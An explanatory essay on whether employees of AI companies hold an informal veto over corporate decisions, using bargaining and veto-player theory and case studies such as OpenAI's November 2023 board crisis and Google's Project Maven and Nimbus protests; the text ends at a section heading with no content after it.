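# Employee veto power over AI company decisions: legitimacy and accountability

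## What an employee veto is and what gives it force

An employee veto is a workforce's practical ability to block or reverse a decision that legally belongs to someone else, usually by threatening to leave. The best-known example is from OpenAI, whose board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to resign, though they had no legal right to overrule the board. Within days Altman had his job back, and most of the directors behind the dismissal had left the board.

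The issue has since spread well beyond that one boardroom. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that any deal the leading AI companies strike with Washington, or with each other, will also have to satisfy their top scientists. Some people think this power protects the public, because the staff understand the technology and may care about its risks more than investors do. Others see a small, very well-paid group that nobody chose and nobody can remove.

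### Who has the right to decide

Formal authority is the legal right to decide. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains who holds that right under Delaware company law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic. In an ordinary corporation, the shareholders elect a board of directors to oversee the company. The directors owe their duties to the shareholders, who can vote them out or sue them. Lawsuits rarely succeed, because under the "business judgment rule" courts do not second-guess a decision that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest.

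In a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public purpose. Employees are among those affected, but they are entitled only to have their interests considered, because only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth, can sue over how the directors balance these interests.

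A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duties to the charity's purposes, and usually only a fellow director or the state's attorney general can sue to enforce those duties. OpenAI's board in 2023 was a nonprofit board, so even Microsoft, which had invested billions in the company, had no vote on who ran it.

None of these arrangements gives employees decision-making power. Employees who own stock may vote it, but only as shareholders.

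### What counts as a veto

Employees influence companies in many ways that fall short of a veto. They give advice, which a manager is free to ignore. They also protest. In 2026, more than 600 Google employees signed a letter asking their chief executive to keep the company's AI out of classified military work, but Google signed its deal with the Pentagon anyway, according to Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*. Some employees blow the whistle by taking information to a regulator or the press, which then decides what to do with it. Others resign. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in 2026 and publicly attacked its safety practices, and several colleagues who stayed endorsed his criticism. A company can withstand one departure, even an embarrassing one. Any of these actions can become a veto if enough employees join in and the company cannot do without them.

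Employees with that kind of leverage can use it in three ways. They can block something the company has proposed but not yet done. Google's staff probably did this in 2018, when some 3,000 signed a letter against Project Maven, an AI contract with the Pentagon, and the company announced two months later that it would not renew it. They can reverse something the company has already done, as at OpenAI. Or they can force the company to do something new. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, gives the example of a one-day walkout by 20,000 Google employees and contractors over sexual harassment. The walkout contributed to the end of "forced arbitration" for full-time staff, which had kept their disputes with the company out of court.

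Strictly speaking, forcing a company to adopt a new policy is more than a veto. Someone with a veto can only reject what others propose. Employees who force a new policy are writing the proposal themselves, so they need to agree on what they want as well as on what they oppose.

The word is easy to overuse, so it helps to have a test. An episode counts as an employee veto if four things are true:

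1. People with formal authority had made a decision, or had settled on one.
2. Employees organised against it, so that those in charge faced a group and not a scatter of complaints.
3. Refusing the employees carried a credible cost, such as mass departures or a halt to important work.
4. The decision changed, and it would not have changed without the pressure.

Most claimed vetoes have trouble meeting the fourth condition. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had openly criticised. Around the same time, OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California, and employees told Curi that they had helped push the company to support them. But executives were also reacting to a public backlash and a run of safety incidents, and they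 had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it. OpenAI's spokesperson attributed the policy changes to what the company was seeing in its own technology. On this evidence, the employees had influence, but nobody outside the company can say whether they had a veto.

The test also misses cases where employees influence a decision without acting. An executive may drop a plan at the drafting stage because he knows the researchers would revolt, so no one writes a letter or makes a threat. An OpenAI investor told Axios that the heads of AI companies must put safety first and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. If executives believe this, much of employees' power never leads to an open dispute.

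### Exit, voice and the price of saying no

Explanations of such power usually start with the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which observes that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). An exit threat, in which employees say they will resign unless a decision changes, combines the two. It is a form of voice, and managers listen because the employees might leave.

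How closely directors listen to staff depends on the staff's bargaining power. Belfield uses a definition from labour economics, in which a side is strong if it can impose costs on the other for failing to agree and can bear its own. Let L be what the company would lose if its staff walked out, p the probability the directors assign to a walkout, and C what it would cost them to give in. Directors who care only about those costs give in when p × L is greater than C. If a walkout would destroy $10 billion of value and the directors put its chance at one in five, they should concede anything that costs them less than $2 billion.

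What employees would lose by leaving affects p, because a threat to leave a good job with no other lined up is hard to believe. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff could say they would go to Microsoft, where jobs were waiting, so they had little to lose by carrying out their threat. The number of employees making the threat also affects p. Directors can infer much more about p from several hundred signatures on a letter than from one.

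Belfield assessed five factors that labour economists use to predict who wins such contests, and judged that four favoured AI researchers. Their employers' products needed constant upkeep, replacements were hard to find, demand for talent exceeded supply, and the researchers were willing to act together. A small survey of British technology workers found that 16% of those in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers overall. The fifth factor, the structure of bargaining, favoured employers because few technology workers belonged to unions and many had signed non-disclosure agreements that kept them quiet even after they left.

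### Why the skills carry power

Bargaining theory assumes that a walkout would hurt the firm. *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms*, by the economists Rajan and Zingales, explains why a walkout hurts some firms much more than others. The older view held that power inside a firm comes from owning its assets. Contracts cannot cover every situation, so people bargain over whatever the contract leaves out, and whoever owns the factory has the upper hand because the others cannot produce without it. Rajan and Zingales asked what happens when the firm has no such factory.

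The advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi is an example. Institutional investors disliked its direction and tried to discipline the chairman, Maurice Saatchi, by cutting his pay. He left, and so did key executives and important clients. The shareholders still owned the agency, but they had lost a sizeable part of what made it valuable.

On their account, power comes from controlling any critical resource, which is anything scarce that production depends on, whether a machine, a skill or an idea. Control of one such resource can also bring control of others. Saatchi's colleagues and clients had adapted to working with Saatchi and were less productive with anyone else, so Saatchi's talent gave Saatchi control over theirs too. *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998), an earlier paper by the same two economists, treats access to a critical resource as a source of power separate from ownership.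 An employee who has access to the resource and specialises in working with it becomes hard to do without.

An AI company fits this picture well in one respect and badly in another. It fits well because so few people can do the work. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, from early 2025, a venture capitalist who invests in AI passed on a technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, and put the pay of standout researchers at $5 million a year or more. The estimate of 100 is one person's guess. The pay is better evidence, and it kept rising. According to Curi, bidding in 2025 pushed packages for the most elite researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Belfield had cited $300,000 to $500,000 for specialists with little experience and wondered whether a growing supply of graduates would erode their bargaining power, which plainly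 hasn't happened at the top of the field.

Rivals are also ready to hire employees who leave. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes the leading companies as a single ecosystem that shares cloud providers and a small pool of researchers. In the summer of 2026, Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic, and Thinking Machines Lab, a well-funded startup, lost its fourth co-founder within a year. Such departures interrupt projects and unsettle the people who remain.

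Employees take their knowledge with them when they leave. A company can patent an invention, but Rajan and Zingales point out that former employees are exactly the people who know how to work around the patent. They cite a finding that 71% of the firms on a list of fast-growing young American companies were founded by people exploiting an opportunity their previous employer had created. People who left OpenAI founded Anthropic.

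The picture fits AI companies less well in one respect, which is that they depend on very expensive computing. Training one model can take hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars' worth, and, as Brookings concedes, company leaders control those budgets. A researcher without chips is not much of a threat, so the leverage depends on another company having chips and wanting to hire the researcher. That was true of Microsoft in 2023 and is true of several companies now. If only one or two companies were hiring, or if companies agreed not to hire from each other, researchers with the same skills would have much less power.

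Some employees also have much more leverage than others. Only a few people at an AI company get the enormous pay packages. A walkout by everybody works because it includes the few whom the company cannot replace, and because teams lose much of their value when they break up. A walkout by fifty people outside that core might not work at all. In 2024, Google fired 50 employees who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government.

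### One more veto, and what it protects

Employees who hold a veto over a company's decisions are what political scientists call a veto player. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defined a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo, such as the United States Senate or a party in a coalition government. His main result is that each added veto player makes the status quo harder to change, or leaves it just as hard to change.

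For example, a company might train new models at a pace of 8 on a scale from 0 (stopped) to 10 (as fast as possible). The directors prefer 2 and the executives prefer 6, and each group will accept any pace closer to its ideal than 8 is. The directors will therefore accept anything below 8, and the executives anything between 4 and 8. Without an employee veto, the two groups can agree on any pace between 4 and 8.

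| Pace the employees would like | Paces they prefer to 8 | Paces all three prefer to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 to 8 | 4 to 8 |
| 7 | 6 to 8 | 6 to 8 |
| 9 | 8 to 10 | none |

If employees prefer 5, their veto changes nothing, because their preference lies between those of the directors and the executives. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, calls such a player "absorbed". If employees prefer 7, their veto narrows the range of possible slowdowns. If they prefer 9, they block any slowdown, and the company stays at 8 even though its directors and executives both want to go slower.

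Whether that is good depends on what one thinks of the status quo. Tsebelis makes this point himself, calls it trivial, and is surprised at how often people ignore it. It is the main consideration for AI companies, so employee vetoes can't be praised or condemned in general without considering the status quo. If the default is to keep training, a veto protects training. Employees who want more speed need only use it, while those who want more caution gain nothing from it and must force a new decision, which is harder. If the default is to wait, so that no larger model goes ahead until everybody agrees, the veto helps those who want more caution. For example, if the same company starts at a pace of 1, employees whose ideal pace is 2 will refuse any pace above 3, whatever the executives want, and employees whose ideal is 9 will accept every increase.

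The theory needs adjusting to fit a company. Tsebelis's main players get their veto from a constitution or a seat in a coalition, and nobody can override it, whatever they are willing to give up. A board can always overrule its employees if it is willing to lose them. Employees also differ from legislators because the status quo depends on their labour. Researchers can slow training without anybody's consent by withholding their work, which gives a cautious workforce a way around the "keep training" default. Some members of the union that Google DeepMind's British staff voted for in 2026 have talked of "research strikes", in which they would continue minor updates but quietly stop the work that improves the main products.

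The theory itself is also disputed. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* uses the theory of repeated games to argue that a system with many veto players can be stable and still adapt, because players who deal with each other repeatedly can trade concessions over time. Executives and researchers at AI companies also deal with each other repeatedly, which may be why employees get so much of what they want through argument and rarely make open threats to resign.

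### What happens when AI does the research

All of this leverage depends on the company needing its researchers, who are building systems that do research. Lovely concluded in May 2026 that if AI comes to automate its own development, companies will be able to replace their most expensive and least replaceable workers with computer chips. In the terms used above, L would fall because a walkout would do less damage, and p would fall because rivals who can also automate would pay less for people who leave. The critical resources would then be chips and trained models, which a company can own, so power would return to the owners, as the older theory of the firm predicts. *AI safety has 12 months left*, a 2026 forum post, likewise argues that once capital does the work, companies can stop appeasing researchers and serve their shareholders. Some researchers evidently agree, as they told Axios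 that they see a narrowing window in which their expertise commands a premium.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". Under human supervision, the system can complete clearly specified research tasks that would take an experienced scientist several days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

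One counterargument is that automation may well raise the leverage of the employees who remain, for as long as research still depends on people. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. The company also expects bottlenecks to hold overall progress below what its measures of coding and experiments suggest. Losing someone who directs a hundred automated assistants would hurt a company more than losing someone who runs one experiment at a time. The Brookings essay predicted that the power of AI staff would grow as the technology did, and pay up to late 2026 supports that prediction.

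Both sides could be right at different times, since leverage could rise while people are the bottleneck and fall quickly once they are not. Fewer people would probably also hold it as automation advances. If forty people can run a laboratory that once needed four hundred, the veto belongs to those forty. They would be easier to organise than a large staff, but also easier for their employer to buy off. Lovely doubts that employees will use their leverage to stop the automation itself, since their employers want to build it more than anything else. Military contracts seem to Lovely a more realistic target.

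## How OpenAI's employees reversed their board in November 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI had no AI that could replace its employees, so they still had leverage. The decision they opposed was clearly within the board's formal authority, since choosing the chief executive is one of a board's main jobs.

### The dismissal and the weekend talks

On Friday 17 November, Altman was in Las Vegas for a Formula One race when he joined a video call from his hotel. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its directors, told him that he was fired and that the announcement was about to go out. This account comes from *Empire of AI*, for which the reporter Karen Hao interviewed about 260 people, as retold in *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志.

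Four directors had made the decision: Sutskever; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. In its public announcement, OpenAI (2023) said the board had acted because Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered the board in doing its job. The announcement gave no examples. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, and removed Greg Brockman as chairman but kept him as an employee. It expected "a seamless transition".

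Brockman quit the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) cited a report that three more people were leaving, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki.

Over the weekend, OpenAI's investors negotiated with the board to bring back Altman and Brockman, according to Fortune (2023). Murati, whom the directors had just promoted, was trying to do the same. The executives also told the directors to resign and make way for "a qualified board". They later called this a suggestion, but because investors were also pressing the board, it amounted to an ultimatum. By the executives' account, the board answered that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". OpenAI's mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, benefits all humanity. A director could believe in that mission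 and still think the world would be better off without the company, but this was unlikely to reassure employees.

By Sunday the talks had stalled over Altman's role and who would sit on the board, as Chang, Ludlow and colleagues (2023) reported in *Race to reinstate Sam Altman as OpenAI CEO reaches impasse*. That night the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, and Sutskever told staff that Altman would not return.

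On Sunday, Microsoft committed to hiring Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employees who wanted to join them in a new AI research subsidiary, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Staff could now threaten to move there. Because Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power, those who moved could expect to do similar work on similar machines for the same boss.

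### The letter

The employees' letter to the board became public on Monday 20 November, and Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* printed it in full. The signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, which had assured them that it had jobs for everyone. They said they would do so "imminently" unless all the current directors resigned and the board appointed two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and reinstated Altman and Brockman.

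Most of the letter was about how the board had behaved. The employees complained that the directors had never provided written evidence for their allegations despite many requests, had negotiated in bad faith, and, against the company's interests, had replaced Murati within two days. They said Altman's dismissal had put OpenAI's work at risk, including its safety work. They did not discuss whether the charge against him was true.

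The number of signatures grew quickly through Monday. VentureBeat reported about 500 before 6 a.m. (505 in the copy that the reporter Kara Swisher posted) and 700 by the afternoon. Early reports put the workforce at either 700 or 770, so the first 505 signatures represented between 66% and 72% of the staff. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times.

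Sutskever, who had told Altman he was fired, was among the first to sign. Staff had pressed him all weekend to change sides. He posted that he deeply regretted taking part in the board's actions, but did not say whether he would leave the board. His reversal weakened the other three directors, but they still had a majority of the four-person board and could legally have held out.

For a day the directors seemed ready to refuse the employees' demands. A person with direct knowledge of the negotiations told reporters that the board was prepared to test whether employees would really quit. Meanwhile, pressure on the board grew. Investors were exploring legal action, some customers were asking rivals such as Anthropic about switching, and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who joined his company.

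### The settlement

On Tuesday 21 November, Altman texted with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and two of Nadella's senior colleagues about who should sit on a new board. GeekWire published the names they discussed after the texts came out in court. Nadella later acknowledged objecting to two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's AI competitors. By the evening Altman was proposing a board made up of Bret Taylor, a technology executive, Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought Summers was too risky. Altman was not happy with the proposal either, but he wanted to save the company and asked the others whether they could accept it.

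The board agreed that day to take Altman and Brockman back. Three of the four directors who had approved the dismissal resigned, as Courthouse News later reported, and only D'Angelo stayed.

| What the employees demanded | What they got |
|---|---|
| Altman back as chief executive | Yes, but he had no board seat until March 2024 |
| Brockman back | Yes, as an employee and not as a director |
| All four directors out | Three left and D'Angelo stayed |
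| Two new independent directors, such as Taylor and Hurd | Taylor and Summers |

The employees fully reversed the dismissal and got most of the other things they asked for. Their demands went beyond a veto, because they wanted a new board as well as Altman's return. But they had much less say over the new board than over the dismissal. The texts show Altman and Microsoft's executives discussing names, and the outgoing directors had to accept the result. Altman negotiated with the strong leverage that the 747 signatories had given him.

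### What came out later

In May 2024, Toner gave a fuller account of the directors' reasons. In October 2023, she had co-published a paper that described Anthropic's approach to safety more favorably than OpenAI's. Toner said Altman then started lying to other directors to get her off the board (Fortune, 2024). The directors were already seriously discussing firing Altman, and this further damaged their trust in him.

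Much more came out in spring 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Musk, an early backer, claimed the company had betrayed its charitable mission. Toner testified that no single event had caused the dismissal and that the directors had seen "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he wrote the board a memo in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another (Fortune, 2026). McCauley testified to "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. Murati, who had remained a senior executive until late 2024, testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026).

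The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk plans to appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The verdict does not settle whether the board was right to dismiss Altman, because Musk's case was about the charity and its money. Some witnesses had reasons to be hard on Altman. Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats, and Murati now runs a competing company. Still, four people who had worked closely with Altman described him in much the same way under oath, and two of them had signed the letter demanding his return.

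The new board had meanwhile commissioned a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI released a summary in March 2024, but not the full report (OODA Loop, 2024). According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the old board's public statement had accurately described its reasons, and that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion". It also found that they had rushed the decision, without advance notice to key stakeholders, a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond, and had not foreseen that dismissing him would destabilise the company.

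OpenAI presented WilmerHale's review as clearing Altman, and the new board declared its full confidence in him. WilmerHale's narrower finding was that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", which means only that the directors were not obliged to fire him. It doesn't settle whether firing him was wise, and boards often dismiss chief executives they could have kept.

### Who organised the letter, and why people signed

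The employee letter was planned in advance, with senior leaders involved. Twelve senior employees headed the list of signatories, and Murati signed first, according to 中国企业家杂志. AIChief, an AI news site, described text messages that came out with Murati's testimony. In one, Altman asked Murati whether it was time to send the letter to the board, so he knew about it beforehand. Early on Monday, Murati texted Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, that the board was close to resigning because Sutskever had "signed our petition". She also urged Nadella to make a public statement of support.

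McCauley testified that directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them, "There's been an evil coup." Her account is second-hand, since she was not on the calls. The texts are stronger evidence. They show that the chief technology officer was campaigning for the letter and that Altman, whom it was meant to restore, was involved.

Sutskever and Murati have explained their actions in similar terms. Sutskever testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed. Murati told a conference in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), which drew on Bloomberg's coverage. Her claim puts her own role in a flattering light, but it fits the events of that Monday, when customers, rivals and Microsoft were all preparing for a collapse.

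Their explanations matter because both had doubted Altman. Murati had said in 2023 that she was not comfortable with him leading the company to AGI, and Sutskever had said that he should not have his "finger on the button", according to Hao's reporting in Fortune (2025). Employees who signed therefore did not necessarily have confidence in Altman. By Monday the choice was between his return and the likely break-up of OpenAI, and someone who thought him a bad chief executive could still prefer his return.

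### Three readings of the revolt

The employees said they were correcting a board that would not explain itself. WilmerHale's findings support much of their complaint. The directors had dismissed a popular chief executive without warning or a proper inquiry, and for days they told the staff almost nothing about why. Nadella testified that he never got a specific explanation either, and called the board's handling of the matter "amateur city". *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an account by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, likewise describes the directors failing to persuade executives and employees that Altman should go.

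But the employees' demands do not fit that complaint well. People who wanted reasons could have asked the board to publish its evidence or bring in an investigator. Instead, the employees demanded Altman's return before anyone outside the board had examined the allegations. The investigation came afterwards, under a board formed as part of his return.

The staff also knew little about why the board had dismissed Altman, partly because their own leaders kept quiet. Murati had taken complaints about him to the board, and Toner said that she "seemed totally uninterested" in telling her team how much those conversations had contributed to the dismissal. Toner also said that Murati was waiting to see how events would turn out, without realising that she was the one determining them. The directors may have said little to protect the executives who had confided in them. If so, hundreds of people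 condemned the board for its silence without knowing that Murati, a leading signatory of their letter, could have explained part of the decision.

A more cynical reading is that employees were protecting their wealth. Many held a stake in OpenAI's future profits and stood to sell some of it in an upcoming share sale that the crisis had put in doubt. Fortune (2023) described the outcome as a resolution in the interests of OpenAI's shareholders. The behaviour of the four directors also fits this reading. The three independent directors owned no equity and held out on Monday, while Sutskever, the only employee among the four, changed sides.

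That pattern has other explanations, however. Sutskever worked alongside the people who were pressing him, had helped to found the company, and said he wanted to save it. More generally, the threat to OpenAI put its employees' money, jobs, relationships with colleagues and research at risk all at once. Somebody who cared only about money would have signed the letter, and so would somebody who cared only about the mission and thought OpenAI the best organisation to pursue it. Distinguishing between these motives would require evidence beyond the letter, from a case in which employees' financial interests conflicted with their stated principles.

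The third reading is that Altman, Murati and Microsoft used the staff for their own ends. The texts are good evidence for this, as is the settlement, in which executives bargained over the board while employees waited to hear the result. Microsoft gained influence over a board on which it had no vote. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella suggested in the texts, joined the board in March 2024.

Taken literally, though, the claim gives the executives too much credit. Murati told Altman that the letter "wouldn't matter", because the directors did not care if everyone quit. Nadella said publicly that Microsoft would benefit whether Altman ran OpenAI or worked at Microsoft. He testified that Altman had started the discussion about directors and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Staff also pressured their superiors, including Sutskever, over the weekend. Any executives who wanted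 the letter signed still needed willing employees. Hundreds signed within hours, probably because they were already angry.

The last couple of hundred signatures are weaker evidence of what people thought than the earlier ones. Once 500 colleagues had signed, adding a name carried little risk, and leaving it off meant standing out in a company that Altman might soon be running again. Some who signed on Monday afternoon presumably agreed with all of the letter, but others presumably didn't want to be among the few holdouts.

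The evidence suggests that the executives organised a revolt that most of the staff were ready to join. They were ready because the board had said so little about why it fired Altman, and because Microsoft's offer to hire them meant they could threaten to quit with less risk of ending up without a job. Money probably mattered to many of them, but nothing made public so far shows how much.

### Whether it was a veto

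The first of the four conditions for an employee veto is easily met. The board had made a decision, and WilmerHale confirmed that it had the authority to do so.

The employees also met the second condition, organisation, though they had help from people with more authority than ordinary employees. Murati was interim chief executive for most of the weekend, and according to the texts with Altman, she had rehired him and D'Angelo knew. The board replaced her soon after she began trying to bring him back. At that stage the revolt was partly a fight between the directors and the chief executive they had appointed, both of whom had formal authority, and the staff sided with her.

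The third condition is a credible loss from refusing. Losing nearly all of its employees would have been an enormous loss for OpenAI, but a threat to destroy a company works only on directors who mind losing it. These directors had reportedly said that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission, and Murati believed they meant it. In the bargaining terms used earlier, L, the loss from a walkout, looked small to them.

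Microsoft's offer to hire Altman and OpenAI's staff probably mattered most. Without it, a mass resignation would have scattered OpenAI's researchers across the industry, and the directors could at least have told themselves that Altman no longer ran a leading AI company. But the offer meant that Altman would have led many of the same people inside Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could supervise him, so by refusing the employees' demands the directors would have lost their company without achieving what they wanted. This may have weighed on them even if none of them thought of it in these words, and it would explain why people who seemed ready to lose the whole staff on Monday settled on Tuesday.

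On the fourth condition, the decision changed, and the timing suggests that the employees were a large part of the reason. Investors and executives had pressed the board all weekend without success, and on Sunday night the directors were confident enough to appoint another chief executive. The employees' letter came on Monday, and the board gave way by the end of Tuesday. Other things also changed on Monday, including the talk of lawsuits, so the letter was not the only cause. But the board seems unlikely to have given in if most of the staff had been content to work for Shear.

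The episode therefore passes the test more clearly than the other cases described so far, but the employees' veto depended on others. Employees threatened to resign, Microsoft made the threat believable, and executives decided when to use it. The same staff might have failed if Murati had backed the board.

### How far safety was at issue

Several people close to the events denied that November 2023 was a fight between a cautious board and a company in a hurry. Many people remember it that way, and if they were right, the employees would have used their power against safety. Shear wrote that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety" and that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models (Fortune, 2023). WilmerHale found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, or about the pace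 of development. In an email that weekend, which Internal Tech Emails (2026) published in *The fate of civilization is at stake*, Microsoft's Scott blamed Sutskever's growing conflict with Altman "over a variety of issues".

Those statements rule out a dispute about a particular product or about slowing down, but they do not show that safety was irrelevant, because some of the information the directors and executives distrusted was about safety. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reported Murati's testimony that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Murati did not believe him. In Hagey's account, the directors distrusted Altman partly because of what he told them about safety approvals in winter 2022. When Murati summed up the directors' objection for Altman, she wrote that they did not want his "hand on AGI".

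The directors had concluded that they could not rely on the chief executive for the facts they would need if they ever had to stop OpenAI from doing something, though they were not trying to stop anything it was doing that month. McCauley testified that doubts were growing about the board's oversight just as "the stakes" for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said that a nonprofit board should not accept a chief executive who fails to give it complete and reliable information. Schizer was speaking for one side, but it is hard to see how a board could supervise a company without such information.

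The employees did not vote down a safety measure, and there is little sign that most of them knew safety was involved. The board's announcement did not mention safety, and in their letter the employees presented themselves as defending the company's safety work. The fairest criticism is that they insisted on restoring the chief executive before finding out what he was accused of, when the accusation was about whether his board could oversee him.

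The reversal could have affected safety regardless of what the employees intended. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she was concerned the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. When Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the directors he had suggested had a background in safety, Nadella answered that he hadn't thought safety was the problem. But the board later added Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs its safety committee. It also set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline, which gives employees a formal way to raise doubts about the chief executive.

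## What employees at AI companies have otherwise used their leverage for

No other campaign by employees of AI companies has come close to the support for the OpenAI staff letter of November 2023, which 97% of staff signed. Most campaigns have drawn a few per cent of a workforce, and few people have threatened to leave. The campaigns have concerned military contracts, outside advisers, the pace of AI development and one executive's political donations. They are easiest to compare by what decision was at issue, who acted and how, whether anyone threatened to resign, what changed, and whether the change lasted.

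### Google's weapons pledge, 2018 to 2025

Thousands of Google employees protested when they found out that the company was quietly helping with Project Maven, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026). Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 3,000 employees initially signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build technology for warfare. About 4,000 eventually signed, less than 5% of the roughly 85,000 people who worked for Google's parent company, Alphabet. The letter contained no threat to leave, but about a dozen employees resigned in protest.

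In June 2018, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later it published AI principles in which it promised not to build weapons, or surveillance tools that violated international norms. The employees had stopped the renewal and obtained most of the policy they wanted.

Such a small share of the workforce could win partly because Google had little to lose by giving in. The contract was reportedly worth only about $9 million at first, although managers hoped it would lead to much larger defence deals. In the bargaining terms used earlier, C was low, so p × L did not need to be high. Google could easily survive a dozen resignations, but it was competing hard for AI researchers, and a reputation for weapons work might have put some of them off.

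Amazon and Microsoft took over the work from Google, according to Nolan (2026) in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*. Bloomberg notes that the dispute set back the Pentagon's plans for military AI, so the employees caused some delay, but they could only decide what their own employer did.

In February 2025, Google removed its pledge not to build weapons, which had lasted nearly seven years. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, said that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments on national security.

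Google could have dropped the pledge earlier, because it was only company policy. The managers who wrote it could rewrite it, and employees had no contract, board seat or court order to enforce it with. To hold Google to the pledge, they would have had to stay organised for as long as the company was tempted to break it. In 2026, Google signed the classified Pentagon deal that more than 600 of its employees had opposed.

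### The ethics council that lasted nine days

Google's staff have also helped remove a check on the company. On 26 March 2019, Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on ethical questions about AI, such as the use of facial recognition. One of them was Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition asking Google to remove James because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. They did not threaten to resign. People outside Google also criticised the choice of members, and one member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. On 4 April, Google dissolved the whole council and never revived it.

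The council would have been a weak check. Google had chosen its members, who could only advise and were due to meet four times that year. Still, it would have brought in people from outside the company, including some who disagreed with most of its staff. If employees can drive out advisers whose politics they dislike, a company will tend to pick advisers its staff already agree with.

The petitioners' best defence is that they were objecting to one member of the council. Advice on whether AI treats minorities fairly is less useful if those minorities have good reason to distrust an adviser. But that is an argument for replacing James rather than abolishing the council. Google's managers chose to abolish it, probably because that was the quickest way to end the row. The employees had enough power to make the council untenable, but no say in what managers did next.

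### The 2024 dismissals

In April 2024, Google employees held sit-ins at the company's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, to protest Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Police arrested nine protesters. Google kept the contract and fired 28 employees the next day and about 50 in all, some of whom said they had not taken part. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that the company was a business and not a place to fight over politics.

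The protesters were in a much weaker position than the Maven signatories. There were far fewer of them, the contract was worth over a hundred times Maven's reported starting value, and Google had cut thousands of jobs the year before. Threatening to quit gives employees no leverage if the company is willing to fire them.

No Tech for Apartheid, the group behind the sit-ins, kept campaigning after the dismissals. In February 2026, it and other worker organisations wrote to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, asking them to refuse the Pentagon unrestricted use of their AI. They also asked the companies to disclose more about their contracts with US immigration agencies.

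### "We Will Not Be Divided"

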